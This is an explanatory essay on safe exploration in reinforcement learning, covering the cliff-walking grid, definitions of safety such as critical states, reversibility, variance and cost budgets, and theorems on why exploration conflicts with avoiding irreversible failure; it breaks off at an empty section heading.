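# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how it is specified and how it is tested

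## How trial-and-error learning causes harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Nobody tells it the right actions in advance, so it has to find them by trial and error, and some of what it tries turns out badly. A bad move in a video game lowers the score, but a robot that makes a bad move may break itself or injure a person nearby. Safe exploration means keeping harmful events within a stated limit throughout learning, not only at its end.

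### The basic terms, on a grid with a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a small practice task from the open-source library Gymnasium, illustrates nearly all the vocabulary needed here. A player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff.

The program that chooses the moves is the agent, and the grid is its environment. A state is the situation at one moment, here simply the square on which the player stands. An action is one of four moves: up, down, left or right. After every action the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number: −1 for an ordinary move and −100 for a step into the cliff. A fall also sends the player back to the start. One attempt at the task, from the starting square to the goal, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. (Many tasks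 discount later rewards, so that they weigh less in the sum.)

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. One policy takes the agent up a row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal in 13 moves, for a return of −13. Another takes it up to the top row first and needs 17 moves, for a return of −17. An agent that steps right from the starting square, falls, and then takes the short route ends with a return of −113.

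The agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return, but it begins without any of these figures and has no information about where the goal is or which squares are cliff. Unless someone supplies this information, the agent can learn what an action does in a state only by taking it. At each step it can exploit, by taking the action that has worked best so far, or explore, by taking another action to see what happens. An agent that only exploits gets stuck. If its first successful crossing ran along the top row, it may repeat that route forever and never discover the shorter one.

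The agent also often needs to try each action more than once. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the grid, the agent sometimes slides at right angles to its intended direction, so it has to take the same action in the same square many times to get a fair estimate of the action's average outcome.

Falling off the edge does no damage on the grid, because the grid is a simulator, a program that computes what would happen next. The agent loses 100 points and is reset to a starting state. It can fall ten thousand times, and every fall provides useful data. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) attributes most of the field's successes to simulators of this kind, where agents can try things without meaningful consequences. The paper still expects training to move into the real world, because human beings and very complex systems are hard to simulate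 faithfully.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning is still largely confined to settings that engineers can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstration data. This is because standard algorithms need a very large number of interactions, and because an agent that does not know how its surroundings behave cannot be sure what any action will do. On their account, every interaction under uncertainty is therefore exploratory, including those in which the agent chooses an action it predicts is safe.

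### How long a random explorer survives

The most common exploration method is epsilon-greedy. The agent picks a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. A short calculation shows the effect of this method when failure is permanent.

Suppose the agent acts at random 10% of the time, has four actions in every state, and one of the four is fatal. The chance of picking the fatal action by accident is then 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 at each step. The agent survives each step with probability 0.975, so it survives 100 steps with probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. Its average life is 40 steps, and it will probably have died by step 28.

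The calculation already assumes that the agent never chooses the fatal action in the 90% of steps where it follows its own estimates. An agent that knew exactly which action kills it would die at the same rate, because its random actions don't depend on what it has learned. Lowering epsilon only delays the fatal action. At 1%, the agent survives 100 steps about 78% of the time, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is back at 8%, and it explores a tenth as often.

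Assuming that every state has a fatal action is harsh. On the cliff grid, the number of squares with a fatal move depends on the route. The route along the edge has 13 squares where the agent must choose a move, and in 11 of them, the starting square and the ten squares directly above the drop, one wrong move leads over the cliff. If we ignore the small detours caused by harmless random moves, an agent that knows this route perfectly but still acts at random 10% of the time crosses without falling with probability 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so roughly one crossing in four includes a fall. The top-row route takes four more moves, but only its starting square is within one move of the cliff, so about one crossing in forty includes a fall.

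Another way to reduce the harm from exploration is to remove fatal actions from the agent's options. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) describes a quadcopter whose agent chooses among controllers that are each designed to keep the craft safe. A policy that picked a controller at random 10% of the time earned an average total reward of −1,914. The reward fell to −2,143 at 30% and to −2,353 when every choice was random, and the craft then switched controllers almost five times as often as at 10%. The quadcopter flew worse but stayed safe throughout, which suggests that random choice is dangerous only when the options include something dangerous. However, designers must understand quadcopters well enough to build a safe set of controllers beforehand.

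### Safe at the end, safe on the way, able to recover

People who call a learning agent "safe" may mean that its final policy, the one it uses after learning stops, is safe. They may instead mean that every policy it used during learning was safe, or that it can recover from a failure and carry on.

In the cliff grid, an agent can be unsafe during training and still learn a policy that is safe afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rates each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best available action from then on. When 10% of its moves are random, it learns the 13-move route along the edge. The finished policy never falls once the random moves are switched off, but while they are on, the agent keeps falling long after it has learned where the cliff is. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, rates actions according to how the agent actually behaves, including its random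 moves. It learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and falls less, so it collects more reward than Q-learning during training, even though Q-learning's final route is better. Recovery is trivial in the grid because the simulator returns the agent to the start after each fall. A walking robot that topples may be unable to stand up again, and a helicopter that hits the ground cannot recover.

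The main subject here is safety during learning, and good results on the other counts can't replace it. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for learning under safety constraints are safe only at convergence, once learning has settled down, and may break the constraints before then. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tolerates poor performance during learning but requires safety in every episode. This requirement is strict because it includes the first episode, when the agent knows least about what its actions do. It also needs a formal definition of "safe" within an episode, and researchers have offered several.

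### The problem as stated in 2016

Later work most often goes back to the statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

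They wanted exploratory actions not to have harmful or irrecoverable consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Taken literally, this is weaker than the 2026 requirement from Wendl and colleagues. It permits harm when the knowledge gained is valuable enough, whereas the 2026 requirement sets a limit on harm that no amount of learning can justify exceeding.

Amodei and colleagues observed that the usual exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random. R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were good, which makes an unvisited cliff edge attractive. The researchers suspected that more sophisticated strategies could do even more harm, because an agent that follows one coherent bad plan over many steps gets into more trouble than one that acts at random. The next sensible action can often undo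 a single random step towards a drop, but not a sustained effort to explore what lies beyond it.

Yet danger is often easy to predict, and the methods above cannot use even a little prior knowledge to avoid it. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) notes that real projects often handle this problem by hard-coding ways to avoid known catastrophes. A robot helicopter that is learning to fly might have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy when the craft gets too close to the ground, and spins up the propellers to gain height. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it stops working as tasks grow. An agent that runs a power grid or conducts a search-and-rescue operation can fail in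 more ways than anyone could list, and for each rule, designers must foresee the danger, find a way to detect it and provide an escape that works. Exploration makes gaps in the list more serious because it leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, where the dangers nobody listed are likely to be.

I don't think this makes hard-coding obsolete. The quadcopter's pre-approved controllers are much the same idea with more mathematics, and they suggest that hard-coding is still useful when engineers understand a machine's physics well. It is harder to use for tasks that nobody understands that well.

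The same paper called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and grouped existing work into several approaches. An agent can optimise against rare disasters instead of for the average result. It can start from expert demonstrations, or do most of its exploring in simulation. It can explore freely wherever even the worst action is recoverable, as a quadcopter can when it is high above the ground. A trusted policy can take over when the agent gets into danger, for example to pull a quadcopter out of a dive. A human can also approve risky actions, though the agent may ask too often or act too fast for this to work. Some of these approaches reappear in work from ten years later. The method of Wendl and colleagues, for example, hands control to a cautious, known policy whenever the predicted cost of continuing gets too high.

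### What a test has to contain

Amodei and colleagues also proposed an experiment using a suite of toy environments in which unwary agents would run into catastrophes, but with enough pattern that a clever agent could predict and avoid them. They worried that agents might simply memorise the dangers peculiar to each environment, so they asked for a broad range of pitfalls, both physical and abstract.

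Any such test needs a definition of failure, a task, a protocol and a measure. On the cliff grid, failure is easy to define as a step into one of ten squares. The task has to draw the agent towards the danger, because otherwise an agent that stands still gets a perfect safety score. Ray and colleagues checked their own suite for this by running ordinary algorithms whose reward contained no information about safety, to confirm that doing the task well did not guarantee safety.

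The protocol sets what information the agent starts with, whether it first practices in a simulator, when failures start to count, and what happens after a failure. These choices can decide the result. For example, an agent that has already fallen off many cliffs in simulation has an advantage over one that first encounters a cliff during the test.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three figures: how well the final policy does the task, whether it meets the safety constraints, and the agent's average cost over the whole of training. They insist that the training figure include all of the agent's experience, not just separate test runs. On the cliff grid, Q-learning ranks above Sarsa if the test scores only the final route with random moves switched off, but below it if the test counts falls during training.

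## Definitions of safe exploration

Failure is harder to define in most tasks than on the cliff grid, and researchers have given "safe" several formal meanings, some of which rank the same two agents in opposite orders. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) call the term heavily overloaded and identify four uses: consistent performance in varied conditions, respect for stated constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for people to intervene. Formal work on exploration mostly concerns constraints, though some of it also treats consistent performance as a kind of safety.

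### States marked as unsafe

The most direct definition marks certain states or events as unsafe and requires the agent to avoid them. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of it at Siemens for industrial plants. They start from a transition, which is a single move from one state to the next, and call it fatal if its reward falls below a threshold chosen by the designer. They then grade the states:

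- A state is supercritical if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never happen.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical, but at least one of its actions could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

A safe policy never moves from a safe state into a critical one. From a critical state, it returns to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal moves.

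On the cliff grid, a threshold of −50 makes every step into the cliff fatal. The 11 squares within one wrong move of the cliff are critical, including the starting square. No square is supercritical, because the player can always step away from the edge. A safe policy cannot take the 13-move route along the edge, since that route enters critical squares from a safe one. The shortest safe route runs one row higher and takes 15 moves. For safe exploration, Hans and colleagues require that a safe policy exists and that exploration starts in a safe state. Strictly, the grid fails the second requirement because its starting square is critical.

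Their test problem, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, shows why supercritical states matter. The controller sets a fuel level between 0 and 1, and more fuel gives more power. High fuel also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step, the controller can raise or lower the fuel by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5.

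If the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 2, the reward for reaching this state is about 3.1, far above the fatal threshold of −1. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every later step, the humming climbs to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4, and the fourth reward is about −3.1. Any other sequence of actions makes the humming even higher, so a fatal transition occurs by the fourth step whatever the controller does. An agent that judged safety by its current reward would not detect this danger.

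Hans and colleagues call an action fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition, even one in a billion.

### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on ergodicity rather than on a list of dangers. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent in its environment, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An environment is ergodic if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but few physical systems are ergodic, because they can break.

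Demanding a certain return would rule out almost everything, because there is nearly always some tiny chance of a run of bad luck that breaks the machine. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.8. An exploration policy π is δ-safe if there is a return policy ρ for which

E[ Pr(the agent gets from S_T back to s₀ by following ρ) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the time when someone recalls the agent, and S_T is the agent's state at that time under π. The expectation E averages over both the randomness in the agent's path and its uncertainty about how the environment behaves. For a helicopter learning to fly, the condition means it can land safely with probability δ whenever the operator ends the experiment.

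Moldovan and Abbeel argue that labels on states cannot define safe exploration. They construct an environment in which a safe and an unsafe policy pass through the same state and take the same action there, but differ in what they do afterwards and how often. In a simpler example, a ledge has a 2% chance of collapsing and stranding a robot each time the robot crosses it. The probability that the robot can still get home is 0.98¹¹, or about 80%, after 11 crossings and 36% after 50. At a safety level of 0.8, the robot may therefore cross 11 times but not 12. A label on the ledge cannot express this limit, and Hans and colleagues' definition would rule out crossing altogether.

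The return policy also has to work given what the agent knows. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that is sure a way home exists but doesn't know which of two paths it is. They count the trip as unsafe, although in each possible world some policy would bring the agent back. The agent also can't rely on an average of the possible worlds. If a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal odds, then in the averaged model it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying always gets through. In reality, the agent gets stuck half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise the method of Hans and colleagues because it judges safety from a best estimate of what actions do and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

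Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced δ-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition keeps the agent safe, but it may rule out some safe exploration.

Oddly, reversibility also counts a policy that walks off the cliff in every episode of the cliff grid as perfectly safe, because a fall only returns the player to the start. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines reversibility with a safety constraint. Its agent, tested as a rover on an unknown map, takes only actions known to meet the constraint, and it must also be able to return.

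### Low variance and good worst cases

Another family of definitions considers only the return. An agent counts as safe if its return varies little, or if its return is acceptable even when things go badly. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the main versions. With R for the return, one maximises

E[R] − β × Var(R)

where Var(R) is the variance and a larger β means more caution. Another chooses the policy whose lowest possible return is highest.

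These criteria can favor a different policy from the ordinary objective even when the expected returns are nearly equal. In an example that García and Fernández take from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 but could get as little as 44, while another always gets 310, not counting a small later reward that both collect. The ordinary objective favors the first policy because its expected return is one point higher, while the worst-case criterion favors the second.

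The worst-case choice looks sensible here, but it can also make an agent too cautious to act. In 2003, Gaskett tested a worst-case version of Q-learning on a cliff world with random events and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger's own remedy was to ignore outcomes whose probability fell below a chosen threshold. This makes the agent less cautious, but a disaster with a probability just below the threshold then has no effect on the policy.

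Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging over the bad tail. Applied to harm instead of return, it is the average total cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, and the constraint is

CVaR_α(total cost) ≤ d

If α is 5%, a designer checks whether the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is within the limit d.

Variance has a more basic weakness as a measure of safety, because an agent that does the same harm in every episode can have zero variance. A cliff-walking agent that falls once at the start of every episode and then follows the short route always has a return of −113, so its variance is zero. An agent that takes the top row and falls on one crossing in forty has a higher variance, even though it falls far less often. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, found the same problem in a grid world,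 where heading for the error states as fast as possible gave no more variance than heading for the goal. García and Fernández add that variance penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, and can understate rare but severe events.

### A separate cost with a limit

The most common approach leaves the reward alone and adds a second number, the cost. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the environment returns a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ at each step t. The agent's problem is to

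maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where the sums run over an episode and d is the cost budget. There may be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. Often the cost is simply 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, and the expected total is then the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. Five of them cover the main differences:

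- Limit on expected total cost: E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.
- Chance constraint: Pr(the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode) ≤ p.
- Limit on expected cost at every step: E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t.
- Limit on total cost with probability 1: Pr(Σ cₜ ≤ d) = 1.
- Limit on every step with probability 1: Pr(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t.

The other two are special cases. One counts visits to unsafe states, and the other uses the same limit at every step.

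Whether a limit on the average is enough depends on the harm. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If its energy use only averages out at the battery's capacity, the car may run flat on half its trips, so the limit on total energy use must hold on every trip. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about Mars rovers, where a single violation may end the mission.

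Their paper puts the limit on every step, requires it with probability 1 during training as well as afterwards, and lets it change over time. They call this the generalized safe exploration problem. The changing limit makes it possible to restate a limit on total cost as a limit on each step. Let bₜ be the budget left at step t. Without discounting,

b₁ = d and bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

The total cost stays within the budget d exactly when the cost of each step, cₜ, is at most the remaining budget, bₜ. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an agent that has taken 20 unsafe steps may take 5 more. After 25, bₜ is zero and it may not take another. The agent therefore only has to predict whether the next action fits within the remaining budget, rather than the cost of a whole episode.

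The 2024 survey sorts the seven formulations into those that limit averages and those that must hold with probability 1, and treats the chance constraint separately. The limit on expected cost at every step is the most general of the averages, and the changing limit on every step is the most general of the guarantees. The 2023 paper had also treated the expected number of visits to unsafe states as a case of its guarantee, but only by redefining the cost of a step as an average that depends on the agent's policy. The survey groups this count with the averages, which seems better because a limit on an average cannot guarantee anything about a single episode.

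Guaranteeing safety at every step requires strong assumptions. If the limit is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5, for example, the agent has no safe action. To deal with this, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere. They also assume that the agent can reliably bound the cost of an action it has not tried. These bounds hold only with high probability, so the resulting algorithm keeps the agent safe with high probability, although the formal problem requires certainty.

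Moldovan and Abbeel set out to make exploration safe without something close to an emergency stop. If one action always takes the agent home, every state is recoverable and their condition holds automatically. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a stop may be too expensive in hazardous or remote places, where people would have to rescue the machine. It leaves for future work an agent that learns its own way back.

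### Two policies with the same expected cost

A small example shows how much these definitions can differ. Episodes last 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25 per episode. A steady policy is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode. An erratic policy is safe throughout 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the other one. Its expected cost per episode is 1,000 / 40 = 25, the same as the steady policy's.

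| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 25 per episode | 25: met | 25: met |
| At most a 5% chance of any unsafe step in an episode | 100%: broken | 2.5%: met |
| Total cost of at most 25 in every episode | always 25: met | 1,000 in one episode of 40: broken |
| Average cost of at most 25 in the worst 5% of episodes | 25: met | 500: broken |
| No unsafe step at all | broken | broken |

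The figure is 500 because the disastrous episodes make up half of the worst 5%, and the other half have a cost of zero. Heger's rule of ignoring rare outcomes, with a 5% cut-off, would instead exclude the disasters and give the erratic policy a cost of zero.

Limiting expected cost to 0.025 at every step gives yet another result. The erratic policy meets this limit because it has a 1 in 40 chance of being unsafe at any given step. The steady policy meets it if its 25 unsafe steps fall at random times. But if they are always the first 25 steps of the episode, its expected cost at each of them is 1, which is forty times the limit.

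The two policies have the same expected cost, but which is safer depends on how unsafe steps cause harm. If each unsafe step causes a small amount of wear on a gearbox, the harm adds up and the policies are equally bad. If the first unsafe step of an episode injures someone and later ones add little harm, the steady policy is forty times worse, because over 1,000 episodes it injures 1,000 people while the erratic policy injures about 25. If the machine can withstand 25 unsafe steps but breaks at 100, only the erratic policy breaks it.

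A budget on expected cost can still limit the chance of a violation, but it must be very small. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, a rule known as Boole's inequality. That sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so

Pr(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

With a budget of 25, the inequality only limits the probability of a violation to at most 25, which is true of every probability. With a budget of 0.05, it limits that probability to at most 5%. Wachi, Shen and Sui note that this makes the expected count a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. Every policy that meets a budget of 0.05 also meets the 5% chance constraint, but the erratic policy meets only the chance constraint, because its chance of violation is 2.5% and its expected count is 500 times the budget.

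### When expected cost equals the chance of failure

The two definitions agree exactly if failure is permanent and costs 1 once. Suppose a walking robot cannot get up after a fall, and the environment charges a cost of 1 for the fall and nothing afterwards. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't, so

E[total cost] = 1 × Pr(fall) + 0 × Pr(no fall) = Pr(fall)

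A budget of 0.05 now means the same as "at most a 5% chance of falling". Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for any set of error states that end the episode. They add a state after the error states and assign the cost to the transition into it, so that the cost occurs only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a similar method. Its agent passes through one unsafe state with a cost of 1 and then stays forever in another with a cost of 0.

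The equality fails if the environment keeps adding cost after the failure. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 1 for every step on the ground, a robot that falls at step 100 accumulates a cost of 901, and one that falls at step 900 accumulates 101, although each fell once. An agent can therefore stay within a budget on this cost by falling later as well as by falling less often.

Discounting also breaks the equality. If each later step counts for 99% of the one before, a fall at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, to the total. A robot that is certain to fall at step 500 would therefore meet a budget of 0.01. Wagener and colleagues show that the discounted cost can still be interpreted as a probability, namely the chance of failure averaged over episodes of different lengths, with most of the weight on short ones. With a discount of 0.99, the typical length is about 100 steps,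 so the discounted cost is a poor measure of safety for a machine that has to run for thousands of steps.

### Why constraints became the standard, and an objection

Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to specify safe exploration. They compared this approach to safety engineering, which keeps a system away from hazards. They saw two problems with the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens.

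One argument for a cost budget over a penalty is that a designer cannot work out the right penalty in advance. On the cliff grid with 10% random moves, taking the top row adds four moves and cuts falls from about 24% of crossings to 2.5%. Ignoring the moves that falls waste, the edge route earns more on average whenever the penalty for a fall is below about 18 points. A designer who wants at most one fall in ten crossings therefore needs a penalty above that, but cannot calculate it without knowing the odds of falling on both routes, which nobody knows before training in a real task. With a cost budget, the designer simply sets the limit to 0.1. Geibel and Wysotzki similarly objected that a large negative reward usually steers the agent away from error states but leaves the remaining risk unknown. Their example is a chemical plant, where the return is the plant's yield and it seems wrong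 to put an explosion that may kill people on the same scale.

The other problem is that a fixed penalty may produce a safe policy by the end of training, but it does nothing to keep the agent within a limit while it learns. Ray and colleagues also reject measures based on variance or the worst return, because these still combine safety and task performance into one number. They note that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing unsafe behavior further makes no useful difference. A budget can specify that point, but there is no standard way to specify it in a weighted sum of reward and penalty.

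Ray and colleagues are equally critical of reversibility. They accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots, but object that it forbids good irreversible acts along with bad ones. A surgical robot's removal of a tumour, for example, is irreversible but desirable. Reversibility also permits any harm that the agent itself can recover from, as the cliff grid shows. A delivery robot that knocks someone over and then drives home satisfies the condition. They do not mention one advantage of reversibility, which is that it can rule out a disaster no designer thought to list, provided the agent can predict that it would be unable to return.

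The main objection to constraints is that somebody has to write the cost function, so they only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Researchers have long known that a reward function can look right and still produce harmful behaviour. A cost function can go wrong in the same way, by leaving out some kinds of harm or accidentally encouraging others.

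Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning a reward from human judgements can learn a cost just as well. They also expect costs to be easier to learn and reuse than rewards. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

The reply is plausible for harms that look alike from task to task, but its proponents acknowledge that it is a conjecture. Their benchmark doesn't test it, because the environments already specify the costs. Some of the benchmark's easier tasks also illustrate the objection on a small scale: a fragile vase stands in the robot's way, and hitting it incurs no cost. The designers omitted this cost on purpose, but an agent cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A separate cost makes the safety requirement easier to state and check, but it doesn't ensure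 that the requirement covers everything that matters.

Constrained methods also require a choice of budget. García and Fernández list choosing this threshold as a drawback, since a bad one is either too permissive or too restrictive. Ray and colleagues leave the number to the designer. In their experiments, they also combine all kinds of harm into a single cost of 1 per unsafe step, so brushing against a fragile object counts as much as hitting a moving one.

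### The definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Most benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 still define safety as a limit on expected cost. Tests built around crashes or falls usually count visits to marked failure states, which is the same definition with a cost of 1 per failure. Benchmarks use reversibility or variance as the official measure of safety far less often.

Software is probably part of the reason. Wachi, Shen and Sui found that the algorithms in widely used libraries, such as OmniSafe and SafePO, mostly address either a limit on expected total cost or a limit that total cost must stay within with probability 1. Researchers can most easily compare a new method with existing ones under one of these two constraints.

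A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself require the agent to use only those policies while it learns. Among the algorithms in the 2024 survey that learn by interacting with their environment under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has a proof of safety during training. Seven of the eight algorithms listed for a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability 1 have such a proof. These proofs rest on extra assumptions, such as costs that vary smoothly enough for the agent to predict them.

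Wendl and colleagues apply their requirement of safety in every episode to accumulated cost, the quantity that most benchmarks limit only on average.

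## Why exploration conflicts with avoiding irreversible failure

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee safety, however the designer defines it. If some failures are permanent, the agent also cannot be sure of finding the best behaviour without risking them. Several theorems formalise this conflict, and the methods that avoid it all give the agent some knowledge before it starts.

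### One untried action

Suppose an agent has two actions. It has taken the first many times, enough to establish that it gives a reward of 1 per step. It has never tried the second. With probability 1 − p, the second action gives a reward of 2 per step forever. With probability p, it causes an irreversible failure, and the agent receives no reward from then on.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The untried action is worth 0 if it is fatal, which has probability p, and 200 if it is harmless, so its expected value is 200(1 − p). This exceeds 100 whenever p is below one half, so an agent that maximises expected return would try the action even with a 49% chance of permanent failure.

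The discount does not affect this threshold, because it scales both values equally, but the possible reward does. If the untried action might yield 10 times the reward of the known one, the agent tries it at any risk below 90%. The risk accumulates over repeated gambles. Suppose each success reveals another untried action that offers twice the reward and is fatal with probability 0.1. Trying it multiplies the expected return by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent always does. It survives ten such trials with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and 44 trials with probability of about 1%.

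These calculations assume that the agent knows p. An agent that doesn't could be in either of two worlds, one in which the untried action is harmless and one in which it is fatal. Its observations are the same in both until it tries the action, so it must behave the same way in both until then. Compared with the best policy in each world, never trying the action loses 100 in the harmless world, and trying it immediately loses 100 in the fatal one. If the agent tries the action on the first step with probability q and otherwise never, its expected loss is 100(1 − q) in the harmless world and 100q in the fatal one. The smallest worst-case expected loss is 50, at q = 1/2, which gives the agent a 50% chance of dying in the fatal world. More experience with the known action does not help, because only the untried action can reveal which world the agent is in.

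### Guarantees that assume recovery

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. A typical guarantee is that regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

No agent can achieve this in both worlds of the example. An agent that dies on its first step loses 1 unit of reward on every later step, so after a million steps its regret is about a million. An agent that never tries a harmless action that gives a reward of 2 has the same regret.

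Standard guarantees for reinforcement learning rest on assumptions that rule out irreversible failure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that theories of reinforcement learning typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets the agent at the start of each episode. Under either assumption, the agent can try everything and keep what works.

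A small change to the example shows how much this assumption helps. Suppose the bad outcome is 20 steps without reward, after which the agent can return to the known action. That outcome is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82, so a failed trial lowers the return by only 18. An agent that maximises return will now try the action at any risk of failure up to about 85%, and losing 20 steps' reward hardly affects its average over a million steps.

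### What the theorem on asymptotic optimality proves

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal than low regret. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually act as well as possible from the situation it is then in, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It does not have to make up for earlier mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this goal, because no policy does better from inside the trap.

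Even asymptotic optimality is a dangerous goal. One theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, a condition called "No Heaven". Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it can't be, which the researchers call being incapacitated.

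The proof uses an imaginary environment. Suppose the agent has crossed a crumbling ledge 1,000 times. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the 1,001st crossing and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart without crossing again, and if it stopped crossing for good, it would fail to become optimal in the imaginary environment. It therefore has to cross again. The same argument applies after any number of crossings, and to any behaviour in any situation that keeps recurring. If each crossing has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero, as it did for the robot on the collapsing ledge.

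The result holds for agents whose behaviour converges to the best possible with probability 1. A slightly weaker version covers agents that converge only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents they review try everything even when the No Heaven condition fails.

However, the theorem concerns an infinite lifetime and sets no time by which the agent must be destroyed or incapacitated, so an agent could run safely for a billion steps without contradicting it. The theorem also uses "incapacitated" broadly, for any agent to which destruction is inaccessible, meaning that it no longer meets recognisable situations in which some course of action would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. An asymptotically optimal agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without coming to any harm if nothing in its environment could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues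 accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They argue that it does suit a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose a great deal of control before it became unable to cause a disaster.

Few engineers would set asymptotic optimality as a goal in the first place. It requires an agent to perform well even in the world where the 1,001st crossing leads to paradise. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

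Another of their examples shows how an agent that weighs such possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the action giving 0 forever. The discount is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent therefore stops trying the uncertain action, and will not discover the reward if it starts at step 150.

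The theorem therefore shows that an agent in a dangerous world should not be guaranteed to find the best behaviour in every conceivable environment, not that safe learning is impossible. Weighing probabilities is not enough to make an agent safe, since the return maximiser weighed them and still accepted a 49% chance of death.

### Expanding a set of safe states

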